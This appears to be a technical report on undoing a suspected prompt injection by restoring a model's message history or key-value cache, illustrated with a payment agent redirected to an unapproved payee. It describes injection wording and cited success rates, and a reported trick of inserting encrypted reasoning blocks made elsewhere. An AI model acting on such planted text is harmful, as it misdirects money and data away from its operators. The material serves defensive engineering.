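# Rolling back a language model after a suspected compromise: message history and key-value cache

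## How a language model holds a conversation

Rolling back a language model means returning a conversation with it to an earlier point and continuing from there. Operators usually do this when they suspect that someone planted text in a web page, email or file to steer the output of a model that has read it. An operator can discard the model's latest response and resend an earlier version of the message history. An operator who runs the model on their own hardware can also restore an earlier state of its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far. What each operation removes depends on how a language model processes text.

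### Tokens, prefill and generation

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Phuong and Hutter (2022) give "cious", "ing" and "pre" as typical fragments in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Gulhan, Chitty-Venkata and colleagues (2025) explain in *BaKlaVa* that each run yields one token, however long the input is. A response of two hundred tokens therefore takes two hundred runs.

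A conversation uses the same loop, with some formatting added. The application keeps a transcript, the message history it can inspect: system text (the operator's standing instructions), user turns, tool results and the model's own responses. A template joins these messages into one sequence of tokens, with marker tokens to show where each message begins and whose it is. The served request is the tokens sent to the model at a given step. It is often the whole transcript, sent again at every turn, but it can be just the newest message if the server still holds its computation for everything before it.

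The model handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens it has received before generating any new ones. It can process many of them in parallel because they are all known in advance. In the second phase, called generation or decode, it produces new tokens one at a time. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that prefill is necessary because generating each later token requires certain vectors computed from the prompt at every layer of the model.

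Holding a conversation does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, the training procedure overwrites the weights after each example, while the generation procedure takes the trained weights as an input and only lengthens the token sequence. So when a model produces a user's name ten turns after the user gave it, the name has come from the text in the model's input or from stored computation on that text. A malicious message affects the model in the same two ways. It does not change the weights, so a separate conversation that shares no text or stored computation with the first starts without it.

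### Keys, values and the cache

Nearly all of what follows concerns the transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that moves information from one token's position to another's. From the vector $h_i$ of token $i$ the layer computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three weight matrices:

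$$q_i = W_q h_i, \qquad k_i = W_k h_i, \qquad v_i = W_v h_i.$$

It then scores the query of token $i$ against the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$. A softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, gives

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u=1}^{i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} w_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The output $a_i$ is an average of the values, weighted by how well each token's key matches the query, so tokens that match poorly contribute almost nothing. Real models run several such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer.

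Each sum stops at the current token, so token $i$ draws only on tokens $1$ to $i$, which is why this is called causal attention. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the weights as a lower-triangular table with one row per token.

Now consider the next step of generation. The new token needs its own query, but it needs the keys and values of every token before it. Those do not change from one step to the next, as *PAT* (2025) observes, so the server computes them once and keeps them. This is the KV cache: the key and value vectors of every processed token at every attention layer. Queries need no such store, because no later token uses them. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes the whole procedure in two lines, with $F_\theta$ for the model, $X$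 for a prompt of $n$ tokens, $y_t$ for the $t$-th generated token and $C$ for the cache:

$$(y_1, C_n) = F_\theta(X, \varnothing)$$
$$(y_t, \Delta C_t) = F_\theta(y_{t-1}, C_{n+t-2}), \qquad C_{n+t-1} = [\,C_{n+t-2}\,;\,\Delta C_t\,].$$

Prefill fills an empty cache. Each generation step then takes in one token and the existing cache, and appends one set of entries. Ordinary generation never revises earlier entries. The model's own responses enter the cache in the same way as everything else.

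After prefill, the model works from the cache rather than the text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reflects this in its notation, replacing the probability of a response given the prompt with the probability of a response given the cache. A conversation therefore exists in two forms, the transcript and the attended state. The attended state is everything stored from earlier tokens that the model conditions on at the next step; in an ordinary transformer, it is the KV cache. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) represents a session as a pair $(\mathcal{L}, \mathcal{K})$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the transcript and $\mathcal{K}$ is the attended state, and the model's next action as a function $f(\mathcal{K}, x)$, where $x$ is the served request. The transcript is not an input to this function, so it affects the next action only through what the application sends and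 what the server has stored.

### What a stored entry depends on

Rollback relies on the fact that, in causal attention, the entries stored for token $i$ depend only on tokens $1$ to $i$. This follows from the formulas above.

The tokens are $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. Before the first layer, $h_i^{(0)}$ depends only on the token $x_i$ and its position in the sequence. Suppose that after layer $\ell-1$ the vector of every token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Layer $\ell$ computes $a_i$ from the query of token $i$ and the keys and values of tokens $1$ to $i$. These are all projections of $h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}$, which by assumption do not depend on any token after $x_i$. The rest of the layer consists of normalisation and a small feed-forward network, which treat each position separately. Hence $h_i^{(\ell)}$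 also depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_i$, and by induction this holds at every layer. The key and value of token $i$ at each layer are projections of its vector from the layer below, so they too depend only on $x_1, \dots, x_i$.

In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. From the second layer up, they also depend on the preceding text, because they are computed from vectors that attention has already mixed with it.

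Suppose now that a malicious span occupies positions $m$ to $n$. Two consequences follow.

- The entries stored for tokens before position $m$ are exactly what they would have been if the span had never arrived.
- The model computed the entries for all tokens after position $n$ in the presence of the span, and they may carry its influence.

Li (2026) tested the first of these in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*. He changed the value of one field in the middle of a prompt, such as the status of an order, and compared the caches. The entries before the field were identical (a difference of exactly 0.0), but the keys and values of every later token were no longer valid. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *KVEraser*, a paper on erasing text from a cache, and call the later entries "contaminated".

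The first consequence is a guarantee that requires no detector and no judgement about what the attacker meant. It covers only the span in question, however, and a second malicious passage earlier in the conversation would have had its own effects. The second consequence is weaker because it identifies only where influence is possible. If later tokens gave the span almost no attention weight, their entries may differ so little that the output never changes, and only an experiment can determine how much influence remains in a given case. Both consequences assume a separate stored entry for each token, which some newer architectures do not keep.

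### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in a model's input to make the model do something its operator did not intend. The text may come in a user's message or, in the indirect form, in a document, web page or tool result that the application fetches in normal use. In this report, "injected text" means attacker-written content that reaches the model by any of these routes. The Record, a news site, reports that attackers have used prompt injection to expose the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and to steal secrets through GitHub's coding assistant Copilot.

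Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they read a whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares this weakness with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input to a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack entirely by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because the operator's policy and a stranger's web page are both tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them together. The NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix, which is a good part of why operators want to be able to roll a model back after a suspected compromise.

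Injected text does not have to look like an attack. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, the system text names "finance-desk" as the only approved recipient of a confidential file, and a document, a tool result or a user turn names "red-canary" instead. They used three strengths of wording. The mildest only stated a recipient for the workflow, the second described it as confirmed and the default from now on, and the strongest described it as required and overriding earlier defaults. They tested all nine combinations of source and wording on seven open-weight models of 3.8 to 36 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token. With the injected text in the prompt, the file went to red-canary in 25 of 63 cases. The mildest wording succeeded in 7 of 21 cases and the strongest in 10 of 21, a smaller difference than one might expect. The choice of model mattered far more. Two small models,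 Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B, sent the file to red-canary in all nine of their cases, and three others never did.

The result comes from seven fairly small models and one synthetic task, so it can't show how often this happens in deployed systems. Still, an operator looking at a suspicious document can't rely on how blatant it looks, because a plain statement of fact can redirect an action and a blatant command may have had no effect.

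### A flagged payment

This report uses one example throughout, which follows the same pattern. A company uses a language model to prepare payments. The system text sets a policy that payee A is the approved payee. A user asks the model to settle an outstanding invoice. The application fetches a document about the invoice, and a line in it names payee B as the recipient. The model's first response summarises the document, and its second proposes to pay B. A check compares the proposal with the policy and flags it before any money moves.

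Suppose the policy and the task take up the first 150 tokens, the document the next 500, and the two responses 150 more. The document does not affect the cache entries for tokens 1 to 150, but it does affect entries 651 to 800, which belong to the summary and the proposal. The text of the summary is also suspect, because the model generated each word from a state that included the document, and the summary may well repeat B's name.

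At this point the operator has a suspected compromise, meaning an alarm without proof of an attack. The alarm may be false. The supplier may really have moved its account to B and the policy may be out of date, or the model may have made an ordinary mistake. The alarm also comes late, because a whole response separates the document from the flag. In a long-running system the gap can be much wider. Li and colleagues describe an agent that works for some time before anyone detects hostile instructions in a skill file it has imported. The alarm also doesn't identify the cause. It marks the proposal, where the problem appeared, but the cause could be the document, the user's task or something that nobody has thought to check.

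The operator can respond in several ways:

- Discard the last response. The policy, the task, the document and the summary stay in the transcript, and the model generates a new proposal from them.
- Discard both responses. The document stays, and the model summarises it again.
- Go back to before the document. Only the policy and the task remain, and the application can continue without the document or fetch the information from another source.
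- Restore the cache to that same point, so that it holds entries for the first 150 tokens only. This requires access to the cache, which in practice means a model that the operator runs locally.
- Delete the document alone and keep the text that followed it, in the hope of saving the later work.

Whether any of these removes the document's influence depends on what "removal" means. Editing the transcript does not by itself change the cache. If the server runs a fresh prefill over the shortened transcript, the cache will match it, but if the server keeps the old cache and adds only the newest message, the model can still attend to all 500 tokens of the document.

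## What it means to remove an input's influence

Suppose the payments company goes back to before the invoice document and carries on from there. It could then claim that the document is gone in four different senses:

- The text is gone. The document no longer appears in the transcript, which a text search can confirm.
- The model does not repeat it. Someone who asks the model for the payee on the invoice does not get the answer B.
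- Decisions match. At every request that leads to a payment, the model picks the payee it would have picked in a clean run, one in which it never read the document.
- The state matches. The attended state equals the never-stored state, which is the state the model would have had if it had never processed the document.

The first two are easy to check, and both are weak. A text search misses paraphrases. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, tried several ways of making a tool-using agent forget something. When they deleted the source text, the agent's own summary still conveyed its content in other words. In 80% of episodes in a behavioural test, the agent still acted on a preference that the user had withdrawn, but it never produced the string that a search would look for.

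A different problem with non-repetition is that a model can give the deleted answer without ever having read it, so the right target is not zero. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, deleted one exchange from each of 96 long conversations with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and then asked about it. When only instructed to forget, the model gave the deleted answer in 54 conversations. After an edit that excluded the exchange's entries from memory, it did so in 15. A model that had never read the exchange gave the answer in 13, because the remaining text or the model's training can supply it. The result also depends on how many times the question is asked. In a separate test with 18 questions and 200 sampled answers to each, the model told to forget produced the exact phrase at least once for every question, while the model that had never read the exchange did so for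 three. For one question, the model told to forget produced the phrase in only 10 of the 200 answers, so a person who asked once would probably not have seen it.

### Matching states and matching decisions

Zhang and Yang define the two stronger standards exactly. As before, $\mathcal{L}$ is the transcript, $\mathcal{K}$ the attended state and $f(\mathcal{K}, x)$ the model's action (here, the payee) on request $x$. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the transcript the application means to return to. A rebuild, meaning a fresh prefill of that transcript, produces the state $\kappa(\mathcal{L}^*)$. After the rollback the session is actually in $(\mathcal{L}', \mathcal{K}')$. Attended-state rollback integrity requires

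$$\mathcal{K}' \equiv \kappa(\mathcal{L}^*).$$

Effect-level rollback consistency requires

$$f(\mathcal{K}', x) = f(\kappa(\mathcal{L}^*), x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

where $X$ is the set of requests at which the model takes an action that the application wants to protect. Because the model always takes the most probable token, $f$ has a single value.

Integrity implies consistency because the function has only two inputs, and if both are the same then so is the output. The converse fails because $f$ reduces a very large set of vectors to a choice of payee, so many different states must lead to the same choice. Zhang and Yang prove the slightly narrower result that agreement on a finite set of tested requests, $D \subseteq X$, does not imply integrity. Their examples are the three models that chose the approved recipient every time with the attacker's text still in the cache.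 Those models might have behaved differently on some untested request in $X$. But $X$ depends on the application, and if it contains only the one request they tested, then $D = X$ and the three models are full counterexamples to the converse.

Zhang and Yang's third proposition concerns agents built from two parts, a component that manages the transcript and a serving layer that maintains the cache. If the transcript component works perfectly, so that $\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L}^*$, the agent has integrity if and only if the serving layer ends up with $\mathcal{K}' = \kappa(\mathcal{L}^*)$. This restates the definition with one more assumption, and they call the proof immediate, but it shows that the serving layer must ensure the cache is correct. A content-addressed cache, which the server looks up by the tokens of the incoming request, meets the condition because it reuses only a matching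 beginning and computes the rest. A retained handle is a cache object that the application keeps from turn to turn and extends with new tokens, without checking it against the transcript. It fails the condition, however good the transcript component is, because it extends a state that already includes the rejected text.

So the implication and the composition condition hold by definition, but we need experiments to find out whether real applications end up with stale caches and how often a stale cache changes an action.

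The definitions also take $\mathcal{L}^*$ as given, so integrity means that the cache matches the chosen transcript. This is equivalent to the never-stored state only if that transcript contains none of the injected text. If the company discards only the proposal to pay B and rebuilds the cache from what is left, integrity holds exactly, but the document is still in $\mathcal{L}^*$ and the model can still read it.

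### What a test can certify

Testing can disprove effect-level consistency with one request on which the two arms disagree, but no number of agreements proves it for all of $X$. Agreements do narrow the range of plausible failure rates, though slowly. In *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026), a rollback method that succeeded in 8 of 8 cases had a 95% interval for its success rate of 67.6% to 100%, and after 80 of 80 the lower end was still 95.4%. Such intervals also assume that future cases resemble the tested ones, which is a poor assumption when an attacker chooses the future cases.

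Comparing states is a much stronger check where it is possible. If the two states are equal in a given session, then by the implication above the model will act identically on every later request in that session, including requests nobody thought to test. The comparison has to be complete, however. Ramesh defines the state to include every cache and position counter needed to resume the computation, and compared 94 arrays, seven cache offsets and the full list of next-token scores in each case. (Rounding can make two correctly computed states differ slightly, so a real check may need a tolerance.)

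State comparison also requires the reference state, and the only general way to get that is to run the model on the clean history. An operator who has done this could simply continue from that state. Comparison is therefore mostly useful for auditing a rollback method before relying on it, and makes little sense as a routine check after each alarm.

### Cutting off, cutting out and overriding

We can write the conversation as $P \,\Vert\, z \,\Vert\, S$, where $P$ is the text before the injected text, $z$ is the injected text, and $S$ is everything after it. In the payment example, $P$ is the policy and task, $z$ is the 500-token document, and $S$ is the two responses.

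Removing a suffix means discarding both $z$ and $S$ and returning to the state after $P$ alone, which the model has already computed and later text has not altered. Yao and colleagues prove the same for a whole agent, including its working memory and any plans it has not yet carried out. Up to the step before the injected text arrives, the agent's state is identical to that of a copy that never receives the text.

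Removing a span from the middle means discarding $z$ and keeping $S$. The target is the state after $P \,\Vert\, S$, but only the part for $P$ exists. The model computed the entries for $S$ with the document in its context, and at positions 500 places too far along. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a condition for a correct rebuild that also covers randomness. Given the remaining inputs, the sequence of rebuilt states must have the same probability distribution whatever the deleted text was. That distribution should be the same, for example, if the document had named payee C. For a transformer, this means recomputing the entries of the deleted span and every entry after it. Replacing only the span's own entries can have no effect. When Li did this for a changed field on Llama-3.1-8B, the decision did not move toward the new value (a recovery of −0.028, where 1 is a full switch),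 while recomputing everything after the field switched it fully.

A test of a middle deletion can easily use the wrong reference. In a pilot on 16 of the Gemma conversations, Ramesh compared the edited memory with an independent recalculation from the same surviving entries. Their next-token predictions were practically identical, with a divergence of at most $1.75 \times 10^{-16}$ nats (zero means no difference). But the surviving entries came from a run that included the deleted exchange. The divergence from a model that had never read the exchange was 2.15 nats in the ten conversations that qualified for that comparison. The first result shows that the software carried out the edit correctly, but not whether the edit removed the exchange's influence.

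Telling the model to ignore the document only adds a sentence to the end of $P \,\Vert\, z \,\Vert\, S$. That sentence can change how the model uses the old entries, but not the entries themselves. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) shows this with sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted and has to drop that reading at "ran". In open models of up to 70 billion parameters, the sentence still pushed later text towards the dropped reading, about three quarters as strongly as a sentence in which the noun really is the object. The models had computed their entries for "the deer" before they reached "ran". In the two largest models tested this way, replacing those entries removed almost all of the effect. Ding also tested plain statements that a later sentence corrects. The old value still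 influenced later predictions in eight of nine models, in most of them through the text that followed the statement.

Telling a model to ignore earlier content helps somewhat. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read a stream of changing values for 46 keys and then had to give the latest ones. An explicit instruction to disregard earlier values improved their accuracy only marginally. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, a standing instruction to ignore rolled-back content reduced misdirected deliveries from 25 of 45 to 14 of 45. Nothing in the cache marked which content had been rolled back. An operator may want such an instruction as an extra precaution, but it doesn't meet any of the four standards by itself.

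### Recorded turns and regenerated turns

An operator who keeps some of $S$ also has to decide what the clean run contains, because the later turns include text that the model wrote after reading the document.

Ramesh uses recorded replay, which leaves the deleted record out of the recorded conversation but keeps every later assistant turn, summary and tool call word for word, even where the deleted record caused it. The model processes these turns again and computes new cache entries for them, but does not rewrite them. In the alternative, causal regeneration, the model writes its later turns afresh. Ramesh describes this as a different reference and does not test it.

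Yao and colleagues choose regeneration. They write the agent as

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $R_t$ is everything the agent holds after step $t$ and $o_t$ is what reaches it from outside at that step, such as a user message or a tool result. The injected text arrives at step $\tau$. Their clean run is a twin agent that gets the same observations with $z$ cut out of $o_\tau$. Forgetting is exact if the real agent ends in the twin's state. Because the model's own turns are not observations, the twin writes its own summary and its own proposal.

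They prove that an agent can reach the twin's state by returning to the step before $\tau$ and running forward again, on three conditions. The model must choose tokens deterministically or with the same random numbers. The observations during the rerun must be the ones the twin would have received. And the agent must have done nothing irreversible in the outside world since step $\tau$. The proof goes step by step, using the fact that equal inputs give equal outputs. The payment example meets the third condition because the check stops the payment before any money moves. If the model had paid B, the theorem would not apply.

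The second condition is hard to meet because an agent that writes new turns may call a different tool or ask the user a different question, and there is no record of what the answer would have been. Yao and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by keeping all later observations unchanged. If the user replied "B is fine, go ahead" to the tainted proposal, the twin would receive that reply too, even though it never proposed B. Regeneration therefore replaces what the model wrote under the document's influence but keeps anything a person wrote under the same influence.

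The operator can combine the two methods. Prefill quickly restores the user messages and tool results that would have been the same in the clean run, and the model then regenerates its own turns. If the operator keeps nothing from after the injected text, $S$ is empty and the two references are the same state.

### Three difficult cases for the payments company

In the first case, the application has removed the document from the transcript but kept the old cache. The model pays A, and on the requests anyone has tried, it makes the same decisions it would make without the document, but B is still in the attended state. A company that cares only about where its money goes could argue that this is good enough. Zhang and Yang reply that the next prompt or round of training could erode the model's resistance. They did not test erosion over time, but they did find that resistance can be fragile,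 since one of their models, Qwen2.5-14B, resisted eight of the nine injected texts and followed the ninth. A company that accepts this case is relying on its future requests being like its past ones.

In the second case, the model outputs that it has no record of payee B, but gives B a higher probability than it should. Ramesh produced this combination in a recurrent model. Hiding a record's attention entries stopped all 40 direct answers, but someone with a candidate answer and access to the model's probabilities could still do better than guessing. The Gemma edit had a similar weakness. A test for whether memory had once held a record was barely better than chance when the scores for all records were pooled, but it beat chance for each of 16 records when they were tested separately.

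Whether this matters for payments depends on how the application picks tokens. Suppose a clean run gives B a probability of 0.1% and the edited state gives it 4%, with A getting nearly all the rest in both cases. If the application always takes the most probable token, A gets the money either way. If it samples from the edited state, about one payment in 25 goes to B. For sampled output, Yao and colleagues replace exact equality with a limit $\varepsilon$ on the distance between the two distributions of future behaviour, and the operator has to decide how large an $\varepsilon$ to tolerate.

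The comparison has to be with the clean run rather than with chance, because a model that was never given the document may still assign B a high or low probability. An edit can also overshoot. In the pilot, Ramesh found that the edit made the deleted answers less probable than they were for a model never given them, which is also a detectable trace.

In the third case, the company deletes the document, keeps the model's summary of it, and rebuilds the cache from the shortened transcript. Every entry of the attended state now equals $\kappa(\mathcal{L}^*)$, and under recorded replay this is the never-stored state. But the summary contains the sentence "The invoice is payable to B", which the model treats as its own earlier output. The state is wrong when compared with a regenerated clean run, because a model that had never seen the document would not have written that sentence. Searching the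 summary for B's name would find this sentence but miss a phrase like "the supplier's new account". The company can avoid the problem by removing the summary too and going back to the policy and the task alone.

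## Discarding a response and resending an earlier message history

A company that uses a hosted model has no access to the cache and can only choose what to send. Many applications resend the whole conversation at every turn, as Anthropic describes for its programming assistant Claude Code, so they can roll back by sending a shorter history. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, each text generation request to its API (the interface through which programs reach the model) is also independent and stateless.

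### Saving the list and going back to it

In such an application the transcript is an ordinary list of messages, and a restore point is a saved copy of that list. The procedure has five steps:

1. Save a copy of the list before adding anything from an outside source. In the payment example, this copy holds the policy and the task.
2. Add the new material, send the list and receive the response.
3. Judge the response before acting on it. The judge can be a fixed rule (the payee must be A), a classifier or a person.
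4. If the response passes, append it to the list and continue. If it fails, put the saved copy in place of the current list.
5. Send the restored list, with whatever should take the place of the missing material.

The saved copy of the message history has to be a separate object. In many programming languages, assigning a list to a second variable does not duplicate it, so messages added later would also appear in the saved version.

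The easiest mistake is to delete the response but keep the document that caused it. A "regenerate" button does this. The next request still contains the line naming B, so the model may well propose B again.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* addresses a related problem. Anthropic's classifiers monitor responses as they stream and stop any that seem to violate its policies. The API then returns a normal success code with the stop reason "refusal", so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. The guide tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or to clear the history entirely, because continuing without a reset leads to more refusals. Its sample code clears the entire history. These classifiers look for policy violations, not signs that someone has manipulated the model, but in both situations the cause can be in an earlier turn, which remains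 in the history after the response is deleted.

### The arithmetic of trying again

An operator might keep the document anyway, on the theory that a detector will catch bad responses and a later attempt will be good. We can work out how well that does. Let $p$ be the probability that a draw (one generated reply) is compromised, $d$ the probability that the detector flags a compromised draw, and $f$ the probability that it flags a clean one. A draw passes if it is compromised and the detector misses it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or if it is clean and the detector lets it through, which has probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. If the operator discards every flagged draw and continues until one passes, the accepted reply is compromised with probability

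$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

For $p = 0.5$, $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ this is $0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475)$, or about 9.5%. An operator who stops at the first flag and hands the task to a person accepts a compromised reply in only 5% of tasks. The detector flags 47.5% of draws, and each new draw gives it another chance to miss. Most of the added risk comes from the first few retries:

| Draws allowed | Accepts a compromised reply | Accepts a clean reply | Ends without a reply |
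|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 70.1% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 80.8% | 10.7% |
| No limit | 9.5% | 90.5% | 0% |

Resampling produces more accepted replies, both good and compromised, from tasks that would otherwise have gone to a person. It doesn't make an accepted reply less trustworthy, since about 9.5% of the accepted replies are compromised in every row.

The formula assumes that draws are independent and that $p$ is the same for all of them. When a model samples repeatedly from one unchanged request, the draws are independent given that request. But $p$ depends on the document, and the operator doesn't know its value. Suppose that half of all documents make the model propose B every time and the other half never do. The first draw is still compromised half the time, and stopping at the first flag still lets 5% through. But with a bad document, the model proposes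 B on every retry until the detector misses one, so unlimited resampling accepts a compromised reply in 50% of tasks.

The limited evidence is closer to this second case. Zhang and Yang drew 20 samples for each of nine injected texts from Phi-3.5-mini, one of their most susceptible models. At temperature 0.7, which allows some variation in the output, 178 of 180 samples sent the file to the attacker's recipient. When the model's state excluded the injected text, none of 180 did. (This test kept the injected text in a retained cache, but in their main experiment a retained cache and a prompt containing the text gave the same outcome in all 63 cases.) With $p = 178/180$ and the same detector as above, about 90% of accepted replies would be compromised, and it would take about nine samples on average to get an accepted reply. The test covered one small model on one task, so the result illustrates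 a bad case rather than a typical one.

At temperature zero, a local model always picks the most probable token, so resending an unchanged request should return the same reply. Rounding can occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, but this doesn't make the replies independent samples. If the detector is a fixed rule, it will keep rejecting the same reply and the loop will never end. If the detector is itself a language model with sampled output, it may eventually let the reply through. A detector that catches the reply 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a better than even chance of passing it within seven attempts.

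Anthropic similarly reports that resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal, and it recommends retrying on a different model. For a suspected injection, that may help if the second model is less susceptible, but the second model still reads the document. Removing the document changes $p$. When Zhang and Yang ran their seven models afresh on a history without the injected text, no model sent the file to the attacker in any of the 63 cases.

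### When the provider holds the conversation

OpenAI can also store the history for the application in two ways. The application can send only its new message and a `previous_response_id`, which identifies the response to continue from. OpenAI then retrieves that response and the exchange that led to it. Alternatively, the application can use a conversation object, which has a permanent identifier and stores messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The application can add to this object from any device or session.

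Either way, the application sends much less text than the model processes. OpenAI charges for all earlier input tokens in the chain, even when the application sends only one new sentence. Deleting a message from the application's own database therefore does not change the model's input.

To roll back a chain, the application gives the identifier of an earlier response, and the conversation branches from there. Only responses have identifiers, so the application can return only to points where the model had just finished a response. In the payment example, the model first responds after receiving the document, so the history behind every identifier includes the document. Going back to the first response discards the proposal but keeps the document and the summary. To leave the document out, the company has to start a new chain with the policy and the task.

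The clean option is similar with a conversation object. The company stops using the object and sends its saved messages as a new request. The company needs its own copy of the messages to do this, and an application that relies on the provider's storage may not have kept one.

Some details of OpenAI's interface can undo a rollback or weaken it:

- A developer message (the operator's own instructions, sent as part of the input) stays in the chained history. Text sent in the separate `instructions` field applies only to the request that supplies it. If the policy naming payee A was in that field, the company must send it again, or the model will continue without a policy.
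- OpenAI's WebSocket mode keeps recent responses in memory for the duration of a connection. If the server can't find an identifier, OpenAI advises the client to send the full input instead. An application that has rolled back the chain but not its local copy of the history would then send the document again.
- OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and items in a conversation object have no such limit. A developer can set `store` to false to prevent the saving of responses. One user of OpenAI's forum complains, in *"Conversations" issue with "store": false*, that this setting also stops a conversation from recording new turns, without any error. That is a single unconfirmed report, but if it is right, an application could think it had a restore point that the provider never stored.

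The API reports the number of input tokens it processed for each response, which offers a simple check. After a return to the policy and the task, the count in the example should be about 150 plus whatever the company has added. A count of 650 or more would suggest that the document is still in the input. This check can't detect anything the provider leaves out of the count, but it would catch most of the mistakes above.

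### Reasoning the application cannot read

Many current models write a hidden chain of reasoning before they respond. OpenAI does not show this text to the application. In stateless use, OpenAI returns the text encrypted, so that the application can send it back on the next turn and the model can continue from it.

Suppose the model's hidden reasoning after reading the document included "the invoice names B, so B is the payee". The company deletes the document, the summary and the proposal, but its code treats reasoning items as technical data and leaves them in the list. A search for B's name finds nothing because the reasoning item is encrypted. If the provider decrypts it and gives it to the model, the served request still contains the attacker's claim.

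How likely this is depends on the model and the settings, and OpenAI's rules have changed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, describes a conversation in which input and output tokens carry over from step to step but reasoning tokens do not. It also says that OpenAI's systems ignore reasoning items that aren't relevant to the application's tools. In stateless mode, developers used to have to request the encrypted reasoning items, but OpenAI now returns them by default. On some models, the `reasoning.context` setting can make reasoning from all earlier turns available to the next response. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, lists "current_turn" as the alternative value, which excludes earlier turns. It reports that only GPT-5.6 and newer models support the setting. Using "current_turn" would not fully protect the payments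 company if the model had read the document during the current turn.

OpenAI tells developers who resend reasoning items to preserve the history that produced them. This implies that a rollback that removes any part of that history must also remove the reasoning items that followed from it. When the model calls a tool, OpenAI also advises passing back everything between the last user message and the tool's output unchanged. A rollback can follow this advice by cutting the history at a user message rather than between the reasoning and the tool result it led to.

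*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer's informal account of a weekend project, describes tests of encrypted reasoning blocks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. Changing any part of the encrypted text produced an error, but both providers accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong place, whether later in the same session, in another session or in another customer's account. OpenAI also accepted them across different models. An application that left a stale reasoning block in a shortened history would therefore have received no warning.

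Even if a replayed block is accepted, the model may not have used its contents, and most replays had no visible effect. But in one case, GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number in the first session. When the cryptographer moved the encrypted block to a new session under a different account, the number appeared there without prompting. If the model had been instructed in the first session to keep the data from the user, the data mostly stayed hidden after the move too.

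OpenAI responded that it could not reproduce the report, and the cryptographer sent the scripts only afterwards, too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for developers. The post dates from May 2026 and gives no success rates, so we can't tell from it how often a leftover block matters. But one clear case is enough to show that a block's contents can reach the model in a history they didn't come from. The safe course is to drop every reasoning item created after the document arrived, and the company loses nothing more by doing so if it is discarding those turns anyway.

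The same test suggests a way for an attacker to get text into a conversation. If a chat application lets users insert structured data into the message list, a user could supply a reasoning block made elsewhere. An operator rebuilding a history should therefore accept reasoning blocks only from its own saved responses.

### Replay and fork in LangGraph

Many developers let a framework manage the message list. One such framework, LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, runs an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. A checkpointer saves the agent's state as it runs, including the messages if the developer keeps them there. LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes two ways to resume from a saved checkpoint. Replay runs the agent again from that point, while fork changes the saved state first. In both cases, nodes before the checkpoint keep their saved results, and nodes after it run again,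 including their calls to language models and outside services.

Suppose the payments agent has one node that fetches the document, one that summarises it and one that proposes a payment. A replay from just before the proposal has the same problem as regenerating the response, because the saved state still contains the document and the summary. A replay from just before the fetch removes both, but the fetch then runs again and brings back the same document. The company needs to create a fork in which the state is changed so that the fetch skips this source, or block the source in some other way.

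The `update_state` function creates a fork, but LangChain warns that it "does **not** roll back a thread" (LangGraph's record of one conversation). It adds a checkpoint that branches off from the chosen point and leaves the original history in place. That history is useful to someone who later investigates the attack, but it also keeps the document in the store, where any code that reads the thread's full history can pick it up again.

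The function also applies new values through the graph's reducers, which are rules for combining an update with the existing value. If a reducer appends, a developer who forks from the latest checkpoint and passes in a shortened message list could end up with the old messages plus a second copy of some of them. Forking from a checkpoint saved before the document entered the message history avoids this problem, since there is nothing to remove.

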